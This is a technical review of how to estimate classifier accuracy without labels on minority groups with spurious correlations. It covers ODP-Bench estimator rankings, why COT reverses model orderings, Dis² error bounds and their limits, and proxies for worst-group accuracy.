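In theory, confidence and agreement should both mislead on a group that most models get wrong. ODP-Bench makes it possible to check this on trained networks. Yu and colleagues ran 10 estimators on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 models. They called an estimator effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7. Earlier papers often ranked only models with the same architecture, and most of their correlations were above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is harder but closer to the choice a developer faces.

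Three of the datasets have a single minority group as their target: the 642 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, the 180 blond men in CelebA, and 661 images of ill women in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues took these groups from earlier literature and used each dataset's group for every model, so some models may do worse on another group.

Each of these targets has 30 models, built on two architectures, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each architecture, Yu and colleagues started from three sets of pretrained weights and trained five copies from each set with different random seeds.

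### Ten estimators on three worst groups

Three of the ten estimators are ATC, DoC and agreement-on-the-line. ODP-Bench's version of DoC is only the change in average confidence between the validation set and the target, without the source accuracy. The other seven are:

- **Nuclear norm**: the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per image and one column per class. It is high when predictions are confident and spread over the classes.
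- **MaNo**: a different norm of the prediction matrix, computed after rescaling the raw class scores. It is high when predictions are confident.
- **Neighborhood invariance (NI)**: how often the predicted class stays the same when the image is slightly altered.
- **Dispersion score**: how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's internal representation, measured from the centre of all the images.
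- **Meta-distribution energy (MDE)**: a statistic of each image's energy, a number computed from the raw class scores that is low when the model is confident.
- **Confidence optimal transport (COT)**: the cost of matching the target predictions to labels in the source's class proportions.
- **COTT**: COT with a threshold on the matching costs, tuned on the source like ATC's.

The table shows their rank correlations on the three groups and, for comparison, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs.

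| Estimator | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 | 0.951 |
| DoC | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 | 0.884 |
| Agreement | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 | 0.991 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 | 0.934 |
| MaNo | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 | 0.836 |
| NI | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 | 0.818 |
| Dispersion score | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.903 |
| MDE | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 | −0.832 |
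| COT | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 | 0.980 |
| COTT | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 | 0.990 |
| **Average** | 0.059 | 0.042 | −0.248 | 0.746 |

The three groups have the lowest averages of all 29 datasets, and CIFAR-10-C has the highest. Nine estimators are effective on CIFAR-10-C, but only DoC is effective on Waterbirds, only the dispersion score on CheXpert, and none on CelebA. A developer who chose DoC for its result on Waterbirds would rank the CheXpert models in almost the reverse order. The dispersion score is positive on all three groups but −0.850 on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments.

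COT and COTT account for much of the drop in the averages. Without them, the averages would be 0.304, 0.270 and −0.106 on the three groups, compared with 0.686 on CIFAR-10-C. MDE's signs are also misleading. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* that MDE rises with the model's loss, so it should fall as accuracy rises. Its correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, which suggests that the benchmark reports it without reversing the sign. With the sign reversed, MDE would score −0.037 on Waterbirds, 0.350 on CelebA and −0.535 on CheXpert, and still would not be effective on any of them.

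Unfamiliar backgrounds alone do not cause the failure. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as grass, rock and water, and the models are tested on settings absent from their training data. Nine estimators are effective there, and the average correlation is 0.705. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ mostly changes which images occur, rather than the probability of each label for a given image.

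### Overconfidence, and a control without a spurious correlation

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain the low scores on the three groups. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify blond men as not blond.

Overconfidence explains why the estimates are too high, but not by itself why the rankings fail, since a uniform overestimate leaves the models in the right order. The order goes wrong when less accurate models are at least as confident as more accurate ones. CheXpert fits this pattern, with negative correlations for DoC, MaNo, NI and agreement. The models with the most confident, stable and consistent predictions on ill women tended to be the least accurate on them. On Waterbirds, DoC has a correlation of 0.825, so models whose confidence dropped less on waterbirds on land were usually more accurate on them.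 ATC also uses confidence but scores only 0.219 on Waterbirds, and the benchmark doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether any small, uniform target would cause the same failure, Yu and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They evaluated the estimators on one kind at a time, so that every image in the target had the same label but there was no strong spurious correlation. They included only the five estimators that do not need a variety of labels in the target (ATC, DoC, NI, MaNo and agreement). The average correlation of these five ranged from 0.637 to 0.786 across the seven objects, with an overall average of 0.726, about the same as their average of 0.718 on PACS as a whole. On the minority groups, the same five average 0.294 for Waterbirds, 0.283 for CelebA and −0.498 for CheXpert.

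Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failure. The control shows that a single-class target alone does not make these five estimators fail. However, PACS has seven classes, while each of the three minority-group datasets has two. In a two-class task, agreement cannot distinguish 40% accuracy from 60%, and a model that follows a misleading cue has only one wrong class to choose. The number of classes could therefore explain part of the difference. All five two-class datasets in ODP-Bench are among its six datasets with the lowest average correlations. The five are the three minority-group datasets, Camelyon17 (cancer-tissue images, 0.185) and CivilComments (0.115). A fairer control would be a two-class dataset with a single-class target and no spurious correlation.

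CivilComments also shows how an estimator can work on a mixture of groups and fail on one of them. On its target set of 133,782 comments, which mention many identities, ATC scores 0.806 and agreement scores 0.818. These scores are for average accuracy over the whole set, so they do not show whether either estimator could find the model that treats comments about one religion most fairly.

### Why COT ranks the models backwards

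COT and COTT are among the best estimators on CIFAR-10-C, but they have strongly negative correlations on all three minority groups. Yu and colleagues suggest this could be because both methods assume that class proportions change little between source and target. They don't explain why the ranking should reverse instead of becoming random, but the formula suggests a reason.

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced COT to correct average confidence, which often overestimates accuracy under a shift. COT builds on the observation that a failing model often predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. It takes the model's predicted probabilities on the target and a set of labels in the source's class proportions, then pairs each prediction with one label so that the average distance between them is as small as possible.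 The distance is the largest difference between the predicted probability of any class and its value in the label, which is 1 for the label's class and 0 for the others. This average distance is the estimated error. COT's error estimate is never lower than that of average confidence, because average confidence amounts to pairing every prediction with its most likely class, the closest possible label.

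With two classes the calculation is simple. Suppose a model is certain of every prediction and calls a share $q$ of the target images waterbirds, while waterbirds make up a share $\pi$ of the source. Pairing a prediction with its own class costs 0, and pairing it with the other class costs 1. The cheapest pairing therefore has

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{COT} = |q - \pi|$$

If the target contains only waterbirds, $q$ is the model's accuracy. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,113 of 4,795 birds are waterbirds, so $\pi$ is 23%.

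| True accuracy on waterbirds on land | COT's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 23% | 100% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 100% | 23% |

Once a model's accuracy on the waterbirds passes 23%, any further improvement lowers COT's estimate of it. The model then predicts waterbirds more often than they occur in the source data, and COT counts the excess as errors. A model that gets most of the waterbirds wrong predicts mainly landbirds, as in the source data, so its estimate is high. The reversal would be less exact for real models, which are not certain of every prediction.

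The benchmark results partly support this explanation. COT's correlation is below −0.7 only on the three single-class targets, though it is also negative on CivilComments (−0.350) and on TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs (−0.122). Lu and colleagues say that class proportions shift in the WILDS datasets, which include CivilComments. The explanation also requires most models to be more accurate on the group than the class's share of the source, which is plausible for Waterbirds. We cannot check this for CheXpert because ODP-Bench's tables do not give the class shares or the models' accuracies. If 90% of the source X-rays were labeled "ill", COT would correctly rank models with less than 90% accuracy, so the reversal implies that the label is fairly rare or the models are very accurate.

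A similar argument applies to the nuclear norm, but there the results do not bear it out. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found the nuclear norm the most robust of 12 scores, but cautioned that scores of this kind may weaken when the classes are severely imbalanced. With two classes, the square of their normalised nuclear norm reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + (1-m)^2\big) + \sigma^2 + \sigma$$

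where $m$ is the mean predicted probability of one class over the target images and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. On a group of waterbirds, a model that is certain and right about every image scores 0.71, the same as a model that is certain and wrong about every image. A model that is certain and right about half of them gets the maximum score of 1. Among certain models with more than 50% accuracy, the nuclear norm should therefore also rank models backwards, but its correlations are 0.449, 0.498 and 0.327. Perhaps many of the models are right on less than half of the group, or perhaps the more accurate ones are also more decided, which raises $\sigma$. The dispersion score might be expected to penalise a perfect model for the same reason, since all of its predictions form one cluster, but its correlations are positive too.

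COT would work on waterbirds on land if it used the group's true class proportions, but then the labels would already be known. A more realistic use is a slice defined by background alone. Suppose 23% of the birds on land in the target are waterbirds, as in the source, and the model uses only the background, so it calls all of them landbirds. COT then estimates an error of 23%, which is correct. Average confidence would miss the failure if the model were equally confident on every image. In the training set, however, only 1.6% of birds on land are waterbirds. If the target had that proportion, the same model would have an error of 1.6%, but COT would still estimate 23%. The estimate depends on an assumption about class proportions that only labels can confirm. COT also misses mistakes that cancel out, because a model that mistakes as many landbirds for waterbirds as the reverse still predicts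 the right proportions.

COT and COTT can be very accurate when class proportions stay roughly the same. Lu and colleagues tested them on the BREEDS datasets, where the target data contain new kinds of a familiar class, such as huskies for a model that has seen only golden retrievers. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, with CivilComments for contrast.

| Target | AC | ATC, negative entropy | COT | COTT |
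|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13, new kinds | 29.61 | 9.49 | 15.90 | 5.46 |
| Entity-30, new kinds | 27.57 | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| CivilComments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

On CivilComments, COTT overestimates the error, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the change in class proportions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found a similar benefit from using the training proportions as a reference. Its transport-based estimates of a radar detector's error rate mostly stayed within 10 points of the true rate, even as the detector's predicted class proportions drifted. These results are consistent with ODP-Bench's, since class proportions can stay the same when a new kind of dog appears or the radar environment changes, but they must change when the target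 is made up of one rare class.

### How much the benchmark can show

The 30 models for each minority group are not 30 independent tests, because copies that differ only in their random seed probably have similar accuracies and scores. If the five copies from each start had the same accuracy and score, there would in effect be only six models. A score unrelated to accuracy would then have a correlation with it above 0.7 about 7% of the time, since 49 of the 720 possible orders of six models give a correlation that high. Among the 30 correlations for the three groups, we would expect about two above 0.7 by chance, and there are two. We would also expect about two below −0.7, but there are eight, including all six from COT and COTT. This calculation is rough because the copies do differ and the estimators are related to one another. Still, it suggests that DoC's success on Waterbirds and the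 dispersion score's success on CheXpert could be luck, while the reversal of COT and COTT is probably real.

The true accuracies are also uncertain. With 180 images of blond men, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the measured order of models with similar accuracies is partly noise. The standard errors for the 642 waterbirds and 661 X-rays are about 2 points. Testing all the models on the same images reduces the noise in comparisons between them, but only if they tend to make the same mistakes.

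ODP-Bench also does not report how far off the estimates are on these groups. ATC's correlation of 0.052 on CheXpert could come from estimates all within a few points of the truth, if the models are about equally accurate, or from estimates all 50 points too high. In the table of COT's estimates, a model with 60% accuracy gets an estimate of 63%, although the estimates rank the models backwards.

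The 30 models were also all trained in the standard way, so the benchmark does not compare an ordinary model with one trained to protect the minority group. Yu and colleagues did compare training methods on PACS, where four methods designed for shifted data raised the average correlation from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620. However, PACS has no strong spurious correlation, and none of the four methods uses group labels.

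Each of these targets contains a single class, so anyone who could collect one would already have its labels. The benchmark results are a stress test of the estimators, and COT's failure in particular may be less severe on a target with ordinary class proportions.

### Newer methods and other tests

Newer estimators have mostly been tested on other kinds of shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a three-step method meant to avoid the weakness of relying on the model's own outputs by bringing in an outside model, such as CLIP, that was trained on much broader data.

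1. Adjust the temperature of the outside model until its predictions on the target are as close as possible to those of the model under test.
2. Average the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's prediction matches this average, and count the images below a threshold as errors. The threshold comes from labelled source data.

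Suppose the tested model gives a waterbird on land a 95% chance of being a landbird. The score is 0.84 if the outside model gives landbird an 80% chance, and 0.60 if it gives waterbird an 80% chance. The disagreement could reveal a confident mistake that ATC would miss. This depends on the outside model recognising the bird instead of relying on the background too. The temperature adjustment in the first step cannot help with this, because it does not change which class the outside model favours.

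Li and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 6.53 points for FRAP with CLIP, slightly better than the 6.72 for COTT, the next best method. With SigLIP, another outside model, FRAP's error was 7.32. FRAP was best on only 6 of 18 targets. The ten source datasets include the four BREEDS datasets but none of the three minority groups in ODP-Bench, so the method's main potential benefit, handling spurious correlations, is untested.

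*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, which corrects confidence separately for each class, reports 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. It mainly considers shifts in how images are acquired, such as a change of scanner. It also addresses models' underconfidence on rare classes, whereas the concern with a spurious correlation is overconfidence on the minority group.

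Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight line between source and target accuracy is often an artefact of pooling different kinds of target example. They used a gradient-based search to find coherent subsets of the target in which better source accuracy does not bring better target accuracy. A developer who uses agreement-on-the-line and checks that agreement is linear only over the whole target could therefore miss such a subset.

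Methods that do not rely on confidence or agreement have had more promising results. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers on images altered to simulate a different scanner or a patient of the other recorded sex. It compared the change in average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks ill patients above healthy ones, with the change on real images. The two changes went in the same direction in every comparison between scanners, in 83% of comparisons between demographic groups, and in every comparison that changed both scanner and sex. Pooled over models and shifts, the simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.95. Pooling makes a high correlation easier to reach, because large differences between shifts can hide errors within each one.

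These tests alter a whole set of patients' images to change the apparent scanner or sex, so they do not directly measure accuracy on a group defined by both illness and sex. The method could in principle be applied to ill women alone, since an altered image keeps the original patient's diagnosis. The tests also require knowing in advance which attribute to alter.

*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) looks for failures among individual X-rays instead of estimating accuracy for a known group. It scores each image by how sensitive the model is to changes in that image, then sorts test images into four groups without labels, using the quartiles of the validation scores. The method is related to NI, which had a correlation of −0.786 on CheXpert, but it compares images for one model, whereas NI compares models on one set of images.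 The NI result means that stable predictions are weak evidence of accuracy on ill women, at least when choosing among models, but because of this difference it does not show that the sorting fails.

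## Can unlabelled data give an upper limit on the error instead?

A developer may prefer an upper limit on the error to a best guess, because only an overestimate of accuracy encourages someone to deploy a failing model. The limit can be loose, as long as the true error rarely exceeds it.

The estimators described so far do not guarantee an upper limit on the error. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested four of them on 11 image datasets and found that they usually overestimated accuracy. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, so the estimators were least reliable when a warning was most needed.

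### The critic and the disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², searches for target labels that are plausible given the source but would give the model a high error. It trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. Separately trained copies of a model also disagree, but by accident rather than because they were trained to.

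Let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h')$$

If we treat the true labels as a classifier $y^*$, a model's disagreement with $y^*$ is its error. Its target error is therefore its source error plus its discrepancy with the true labels:

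$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

This holds by definition, for any model and any shift. Since $\Delta(h,y^*)$ is unknown without target labels, Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a trained critic $h'$. They assume that

$$\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$$

Their reasoning is that nobody chose the true labels to make this particular model fail, whereas the critic's training aims at exactly that. An assumption of some kind is unavoidable, because no method works for every shift. This one is at least easy to state. Under it, their Theorem 3.6 gives a limit that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ unlabelled target examples:

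$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

The hats mark quantities measured on these samples, and the last term allows for sampling error. For example, if a model has a source error of 5% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 30% of the target, the limit is 33% plus the sampling term.

The sampling term can be large for a small group. At $\delta = 0.01$, it is 10.6 points for Waterbirds in ODP-Bench, which has 1,199 source images and 642 target images. For the 180 blond men in CelebA, it is at least 11.3 points, however many source images there are.

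In practice the method works as follows.

1. Freeze the model and take either its features, which are the numbers in its last internal layer, or its raw class scores.
2. Train a linear critic on them. One part of the loss rewards agreement with the model on source examples, and the other rewards disagreement on target examples. With two classes, the second part amounts to training on the model's target predictions with the labels flipped.
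3. Repeat with different starting weights and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add the three terms of the limit, using held-out data.

### Why the critic has to be simple

A critic that could compute any function would be useless when source and target inputs don't overlap. It could agree with the model on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the limit would always be at least 100%. Older theoretical bounds have a similar problem because they allow for the worst pair of classifiers in a whole family.

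Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that are linear in the features or class scores. They cite evidence that a linear classifier on a network's existing features can be accurate even after a large shift. If so, some allowed critic is close to the true labelling, and the largest discrepancy among the allowed critics should be at least as large as the true labelling's. If the model would have low target error under every simple rule that fits the source, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated.

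The limit is tighter when the critics take the class scores as input instead of the features, because the scores carry less information and so allow fewer critics. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the main directions of variation in the features. This tightened the limits, but with too few directions the limits fell below the true error for many shifts.

### How often the limit held

The table shows results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods (described below). A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted. Errors are in percentage points, and Dis² uses $\delta = 0.01$.

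| Method | Safe predictions | Mean absolute error | Average overestimate when not safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 12% | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| DoC | 17% | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 30% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| COT | 26% | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Dis², features | 100% | 28.1 | none |
| Dis², class scores | 99% | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| Dis², class scores, no sampling term | 76% | 8.3 | 7.2 |

Subtracting a safety margin from the older estimates doesn't give the same protection. For each dataset, Rosenfeld and Garg gave ATC the margin that made 95% of its predictions safe on the other datasets. Across all the datasets, 94% of ATC's predictions were then safe, and its mean absolute error rose to 15.0 points, the same as for Dis² with class scores. But ATC's unsafe predictions were still 8.8 points too high on average, compared with 0.1 for Dis².

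The limit can hold even if the assumption is false, for instance because the sampling term compensates. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg used labelled target data to confirm the assumption with near certainty on 56% using features and on 26% using class scores. The results for the other shifts in this group were inconclusive.

They predicted that the limit could fail after domain-adversarial training, which trains a network's features so that a classifier cannot tell whether an input came from source or target. Checking whether a critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ agrees with the model is one such classifier, with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$. Training that pushes this accuracy towards one half therefore also pushes every critic's discrepancy towards zero, without necessarily reducing the model's real errors. For networks trained this way, the limit from class scores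 held in only 75% of cases. When it failed, it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.0 for ATC.

None of these tests used a worst group as the target. The datasets cover corrupted and recollected photographs, satellite images from later years, tissue slides from other hospitals, drawings and photographs of the same objects, and synthetic and real images. The four BREEDS datasets are the closest, but their targets contain kinds of object that are absent from the source, whereas a minority group is present in the source but rare. These four datasets also do not reverse any strong spurious correlation. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) used Waterbirds, but it trains networks to disagree so that they form better ensembles, and it gives no limit on the error.

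### A group that makes up 5% of the source

Suppose the minority group is 5% of the source and all of the target. A critic that disagrees with the model on every image in the group and matches it everywhere else disagrees on 5% of the source and 100% of the target. Its discrepancy is 95 percentage points, so the limit is the model's source error plus 95%. This limit exceeds 100% whenever the source error is larger than the group's 5% share of the source, even before adding the sampling term.

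This limit gives no information about how well the model does on the group. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists average and worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for several training methods. The table uses the average as source accuracy, under the assumption that the worst group is 5% of the source.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Average accuracy | True worst-group error | Limit from this critic |
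|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 40.0% | 97.7% |
| GroupDRO, which uses group labels | 97.4% | 14.0% | 97.6% |
| ULE, the paper's own method | 89.6% | 11.0% | 105.4% |

The network with the lowest worst-group error gets the highest limit, because it makes more mistakes on the source.

The limit is more useful when the group is only somewhat more common in the target. Let $m$ and $r$ be its shares of the source and the target, with $r > m$, and let $e$ and $q$ be the model's error rates on the group and on everything else. If the images within each part look the same in source and target, no critic can achieve a discrepancy above $r - m$. The gap between the limit and the true error is then

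$$(r - m)\big(1 - (e - q)\big)$$

If the group's share rises from 5% to 10% in the target data, the limit for the ordinary network above is 7.7%, while its true error is about 4.7%. The limit is nearly exact when the model is almost always wrong on the group and right elsewhere, and loosest when the model's error rate is the same on the group as elsewhere.

### When the restriction on critics helps, and when it breaks the limit

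These figures assume that a linear critic can single out the minority group. Suppose a network's features record only the bird's shape and the background. Let the target be the 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set, which have the same proportions of waterbirds and landbirds as the source.

The critic that disagrees with the model only on minority images is the rule "go by shape" if the model follows the background, and "go by background" if the model follows shape. Both rules are linear in the features, so restricting critics to linear functions excludes neither. The restriction would matter only if the features left out shape or background. The limits below omit the sampling term.

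| Features record | Model follows | True error on the minority images | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | Background | 100% | 100% |
| Shape and background | Shape | 0% | 95% |
| Shape only | Shape | 0% | about 0% |
| Background only | Background | 100% | 56% |

The restriction helps in the third row, where the features contain no background for a critic to use. It makes the limit invalid in the fourth row, where no critic can use the bird's shape, so the true labelling is not among the candidates. The best critic there labels every bird a landbird, which disagrees with the model on 77% of the target and 26% of the source. As an earlier section noted, networks usually encode the genuine feature, even when they score 0% on the worst group. The first two rows are therefore the most likely for ordinary networks, and a critic that uses features would give them a limit that is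 valid but almost always close to 100%.

The second row also shows a weakness in the objective. The background rule contradicts the source labels on all 240 minority images, yet the penalty for this in the discrepancy is only 5 points. Requiring critics to fit every source label would exclude the rule, but would rely on the few labelled minority examples.

Class scores, which Rosenfeld and Garg use by default, carry the opposite risk in a two-class task. Training pushes the two scores in opposite directions, so they behave much like a single number, and a linear critic can do little more than move the threshold between the classes. To disagree with the model on waterbirds that it confidently classifies as landbirds, the critic has to move the threshold so far that it also disagrees on many real landbirds in the source data.

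The invented models from the section on stable signals show the effect. They add a contribution from shape to a larger one from the background. In this version, the classes are equally common and the target contains the two minority groups in equal parts.

| | Weak use of shape | Stronger use of shape |
|---|---|---|
| True error on the target | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| Limit with a critic on class scores | 23% | 50% |

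Both limits are far too low, and the model with more confident mistakes has the worse one. So in two-class tasks, Dis² on class scores misses confident mistakes, as ATC does. The published results for Dis² provide little evidence about this, because only one of the 11 datasets, Camelyon17, has two classes.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) looked at the region where source and target overlap. There the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs, which they argue makes training unstable and the critics more pessimistic than necessary. They stop rewarding disagreement in the overlap and report tighter limits that remain reliable on several datasets.

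The remedy also assumes that, within the overlap, the model's mistakes are no more common in the target than in the source. A minority group violates this assumption if it counts as overlap. If the group is 5% of the source and all of the target, and the model has 40% error on it, those mistakes make up 2% of the source and 40% of the target. The limit could then be as low as the ordinary network's source error of 2.7%. Mishra and Liu's practical version is less affected because it trains a classifier to tell source from target and weights each target example by the predicted probability that it comes from the target. With equal numbers of source and target examples, the correct weight for this group is about 95%, so the critic would behave almost as it does in Dis².

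### Training losses that find the wrong critic

Dis² also depends on how well training finds the critic with the largest discrepancy. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so all these methods minimise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that with more than two classes the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on critics.

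Take an input that is $\rho$ times as common in the source as in the target. By disagreeing with the model there, a critic loses $\rho$ on the source for every 1 it gains on the target, so it should disagree whenever $\rho$ is below 1. Under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss with $K$ classes, the best critic disagrees only when

$$\rho < \frac{K}{2K-2}$$

This threshold is 0.56 for ten classes and approaches 0.5 as the number of classes grows. Between the threshold and 1, the critic agrees where it should disagree, so the measured discrepancy is too small and the limit can be too low.

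The threshold is exactly 1 for two classes, so there is no gap, and Marchant and colleagues confirm that their new loss and the older ones are equivalent in this case. Their finding therefore does not affect Waterbirds or the usual CelebA task, both of which have two classes. Even with many classes, the gap would not affect a target made up entirely of a group that is 5% of the source, because $\rho$ would be 0.05. The gap matters for groups that are more common in the target than in the source, but by a factor of less than about two.

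The new loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for the class that the model predicts. Minimizing it lowers this probability without constraining how the critic divides the rest among the other classes. Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of them. For domain-adversarial networks, the number of cases in which the error exceeded the limit fell from 13 to 6. With either loss, the limit failed more often than it should when $\delta$ was small.

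They also tested the loss in a method that raises an alarm when a critic disagrees with the model more than it would without a shift. The test used heart disease records with five levels of severity, and only ten of the records came from the target data. The method ranked a shifted sample above an unshifted one 91% of the time with the new loss and 82% with an older one.

In a harder test on nine datasets, Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the target images to raise the model's error while keeping the critic in agreement with it. No pixel value changed by more than 4/255. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in every case when half were. It also produced the fewest violations throughout, but the limits failed more often as the share of altered images rose.

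| Target | Altered images | True error | Limit, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Limit, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial frost | none | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| | half | 35.7% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Entity-13, new kinds | none | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| | half | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Living-17, new kinds | none | 69.5% | 84.9% | 77.1% |
| | half | 83.7% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial spatter | none | 30.0% | 84.2% | 100% |
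| | half | 50.7% | 85.6% | 100% |

Marchant and colleagues ran each pair of source and target only once and warn against reading much into single rows. Still, the BREEDS datasets Entity-13 and Living-17 are the closest in these tests to an unfamiliar subgroup. With half the images altered, both limits were too low on each dataset. Where the new loss was safest, this was often because its limit had become uninformative. With no images altered, it gave a limit of 100% for 7 of the 17 targets, including a set of wildlife camera photographs on which the model's true error was 26.5%.

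## Can worst-group accuracy be estimated when class labels exist but group labels do not?

When validation data have class labels but no group labels, a developer can't directly measure accuracy on each group. Several methods instead form sets of validation examples that should roughly match the real groups, then use the lowest accuracy on any set as a proxy for worst-group accuracy.

Researchers mostly use such scores to choose among models, which requires only that better models get higher scores. Few papers check how close the scores are to true worst-group accuracy.

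The simplest approach is to treat each class as a group. Worst-class accuracy can be computed directly from the class labels, but each class mixes majority and minority examples, so it is never lower than worst-group accuracy on the same data. For example, if a model is right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 94% of waterbirds on water, its accuracy on all waterbirds is about 92% when the two groups are mixed as in the Waterbirds training set.

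### Why a model's own mistakes cannot define the groups

A model that follows the spurious attribute gets many minority examples wrong, so its mistakes are a clue to group membership. However, splitting the data into the model's mistakes and everything else can't give a useful estimate of its worst-group accuracy, because its accuracy on the mistakes is 0% by construction. A model that is 99% accurate on every real group gets the same score of zero as a model that fails on a whole minority group.

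Most methods avoid this circularity by using the mistakes of a different model, called the reference model, which should follow the spurious attribute as closely as possible. If the reference model classified a bird as a waterbird exactly when the background was water, sorting images by label and reference prediction would recover the four real groups, and the estimate would be exact.

Real reference models also get some majority examples wrong, which dilutes the stand-in group. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how much. If minority examples are a share $m$ of the data and the reference model predicts the spurious attribute with error rate $\epsilon$, then

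$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{reference model wrong}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,m}{(1-\epsilon)\,m + \epsilon\,(1-m)}$$

With $m$ = 5% and $\epsilon$ = 2%, 72% of the reference model's mistakes are minority examples. A model with 60% accuracy on the minority and 98% elsewhere would score about 71% on these mistakes, if the majority examples among them are no harder than usual. With balanced data ($m$ = 50%), minority examples make up 98% of the mistakes and the model would score about 61%. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds therefore makes these methods look more accurate than they would be on a random sample of the skewed data.

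Majority examples that the reference model gets wrong may also be unusually hard or mislabelled, which lowers the score. Suppose the reference model's mistakes are 45 minority images and 20 mislabelled majority images. A model that recognises every bird correctly is marked wrong on those 20, so it scores 45 out of 65, or 69%, although its accuracy on the minority is 100%.

With two classes, when the reference model gets an example wrong, another model gets it right exactly when the two disagree. The other model's accuracy on the reference model's errors is therefore its disagreement rate with the reference model on those examples. Class labels are needed to identify the errors, because agreement alone cannot distinguish 40% accuracy from 60%.

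### Five ways to form the groups

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, present their criterion as an estimate of accuracy on under-represented populations. Their poster, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, gives the steps:

1. Train a reference model for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, using the settings that give the highest average accuracy on the validation data. Such a short training run encourages the model to rely on the spurious attribute.
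2. Mark each validation example as minority if the reference model gets it wrong, and as majority otherwise.
3. Measure the worst-group accuracy of the model under test on these marked groups.
4. Repeat with several reference models $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and average the results.

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{WGA}(f;\, r_i)$$

Here $\text{WGA}(f; r_i)$ is the worst-group accuracy of model $f$ on the groups defined by $r_i$. Averaging gives more influence to examples that several reference models get wrong.

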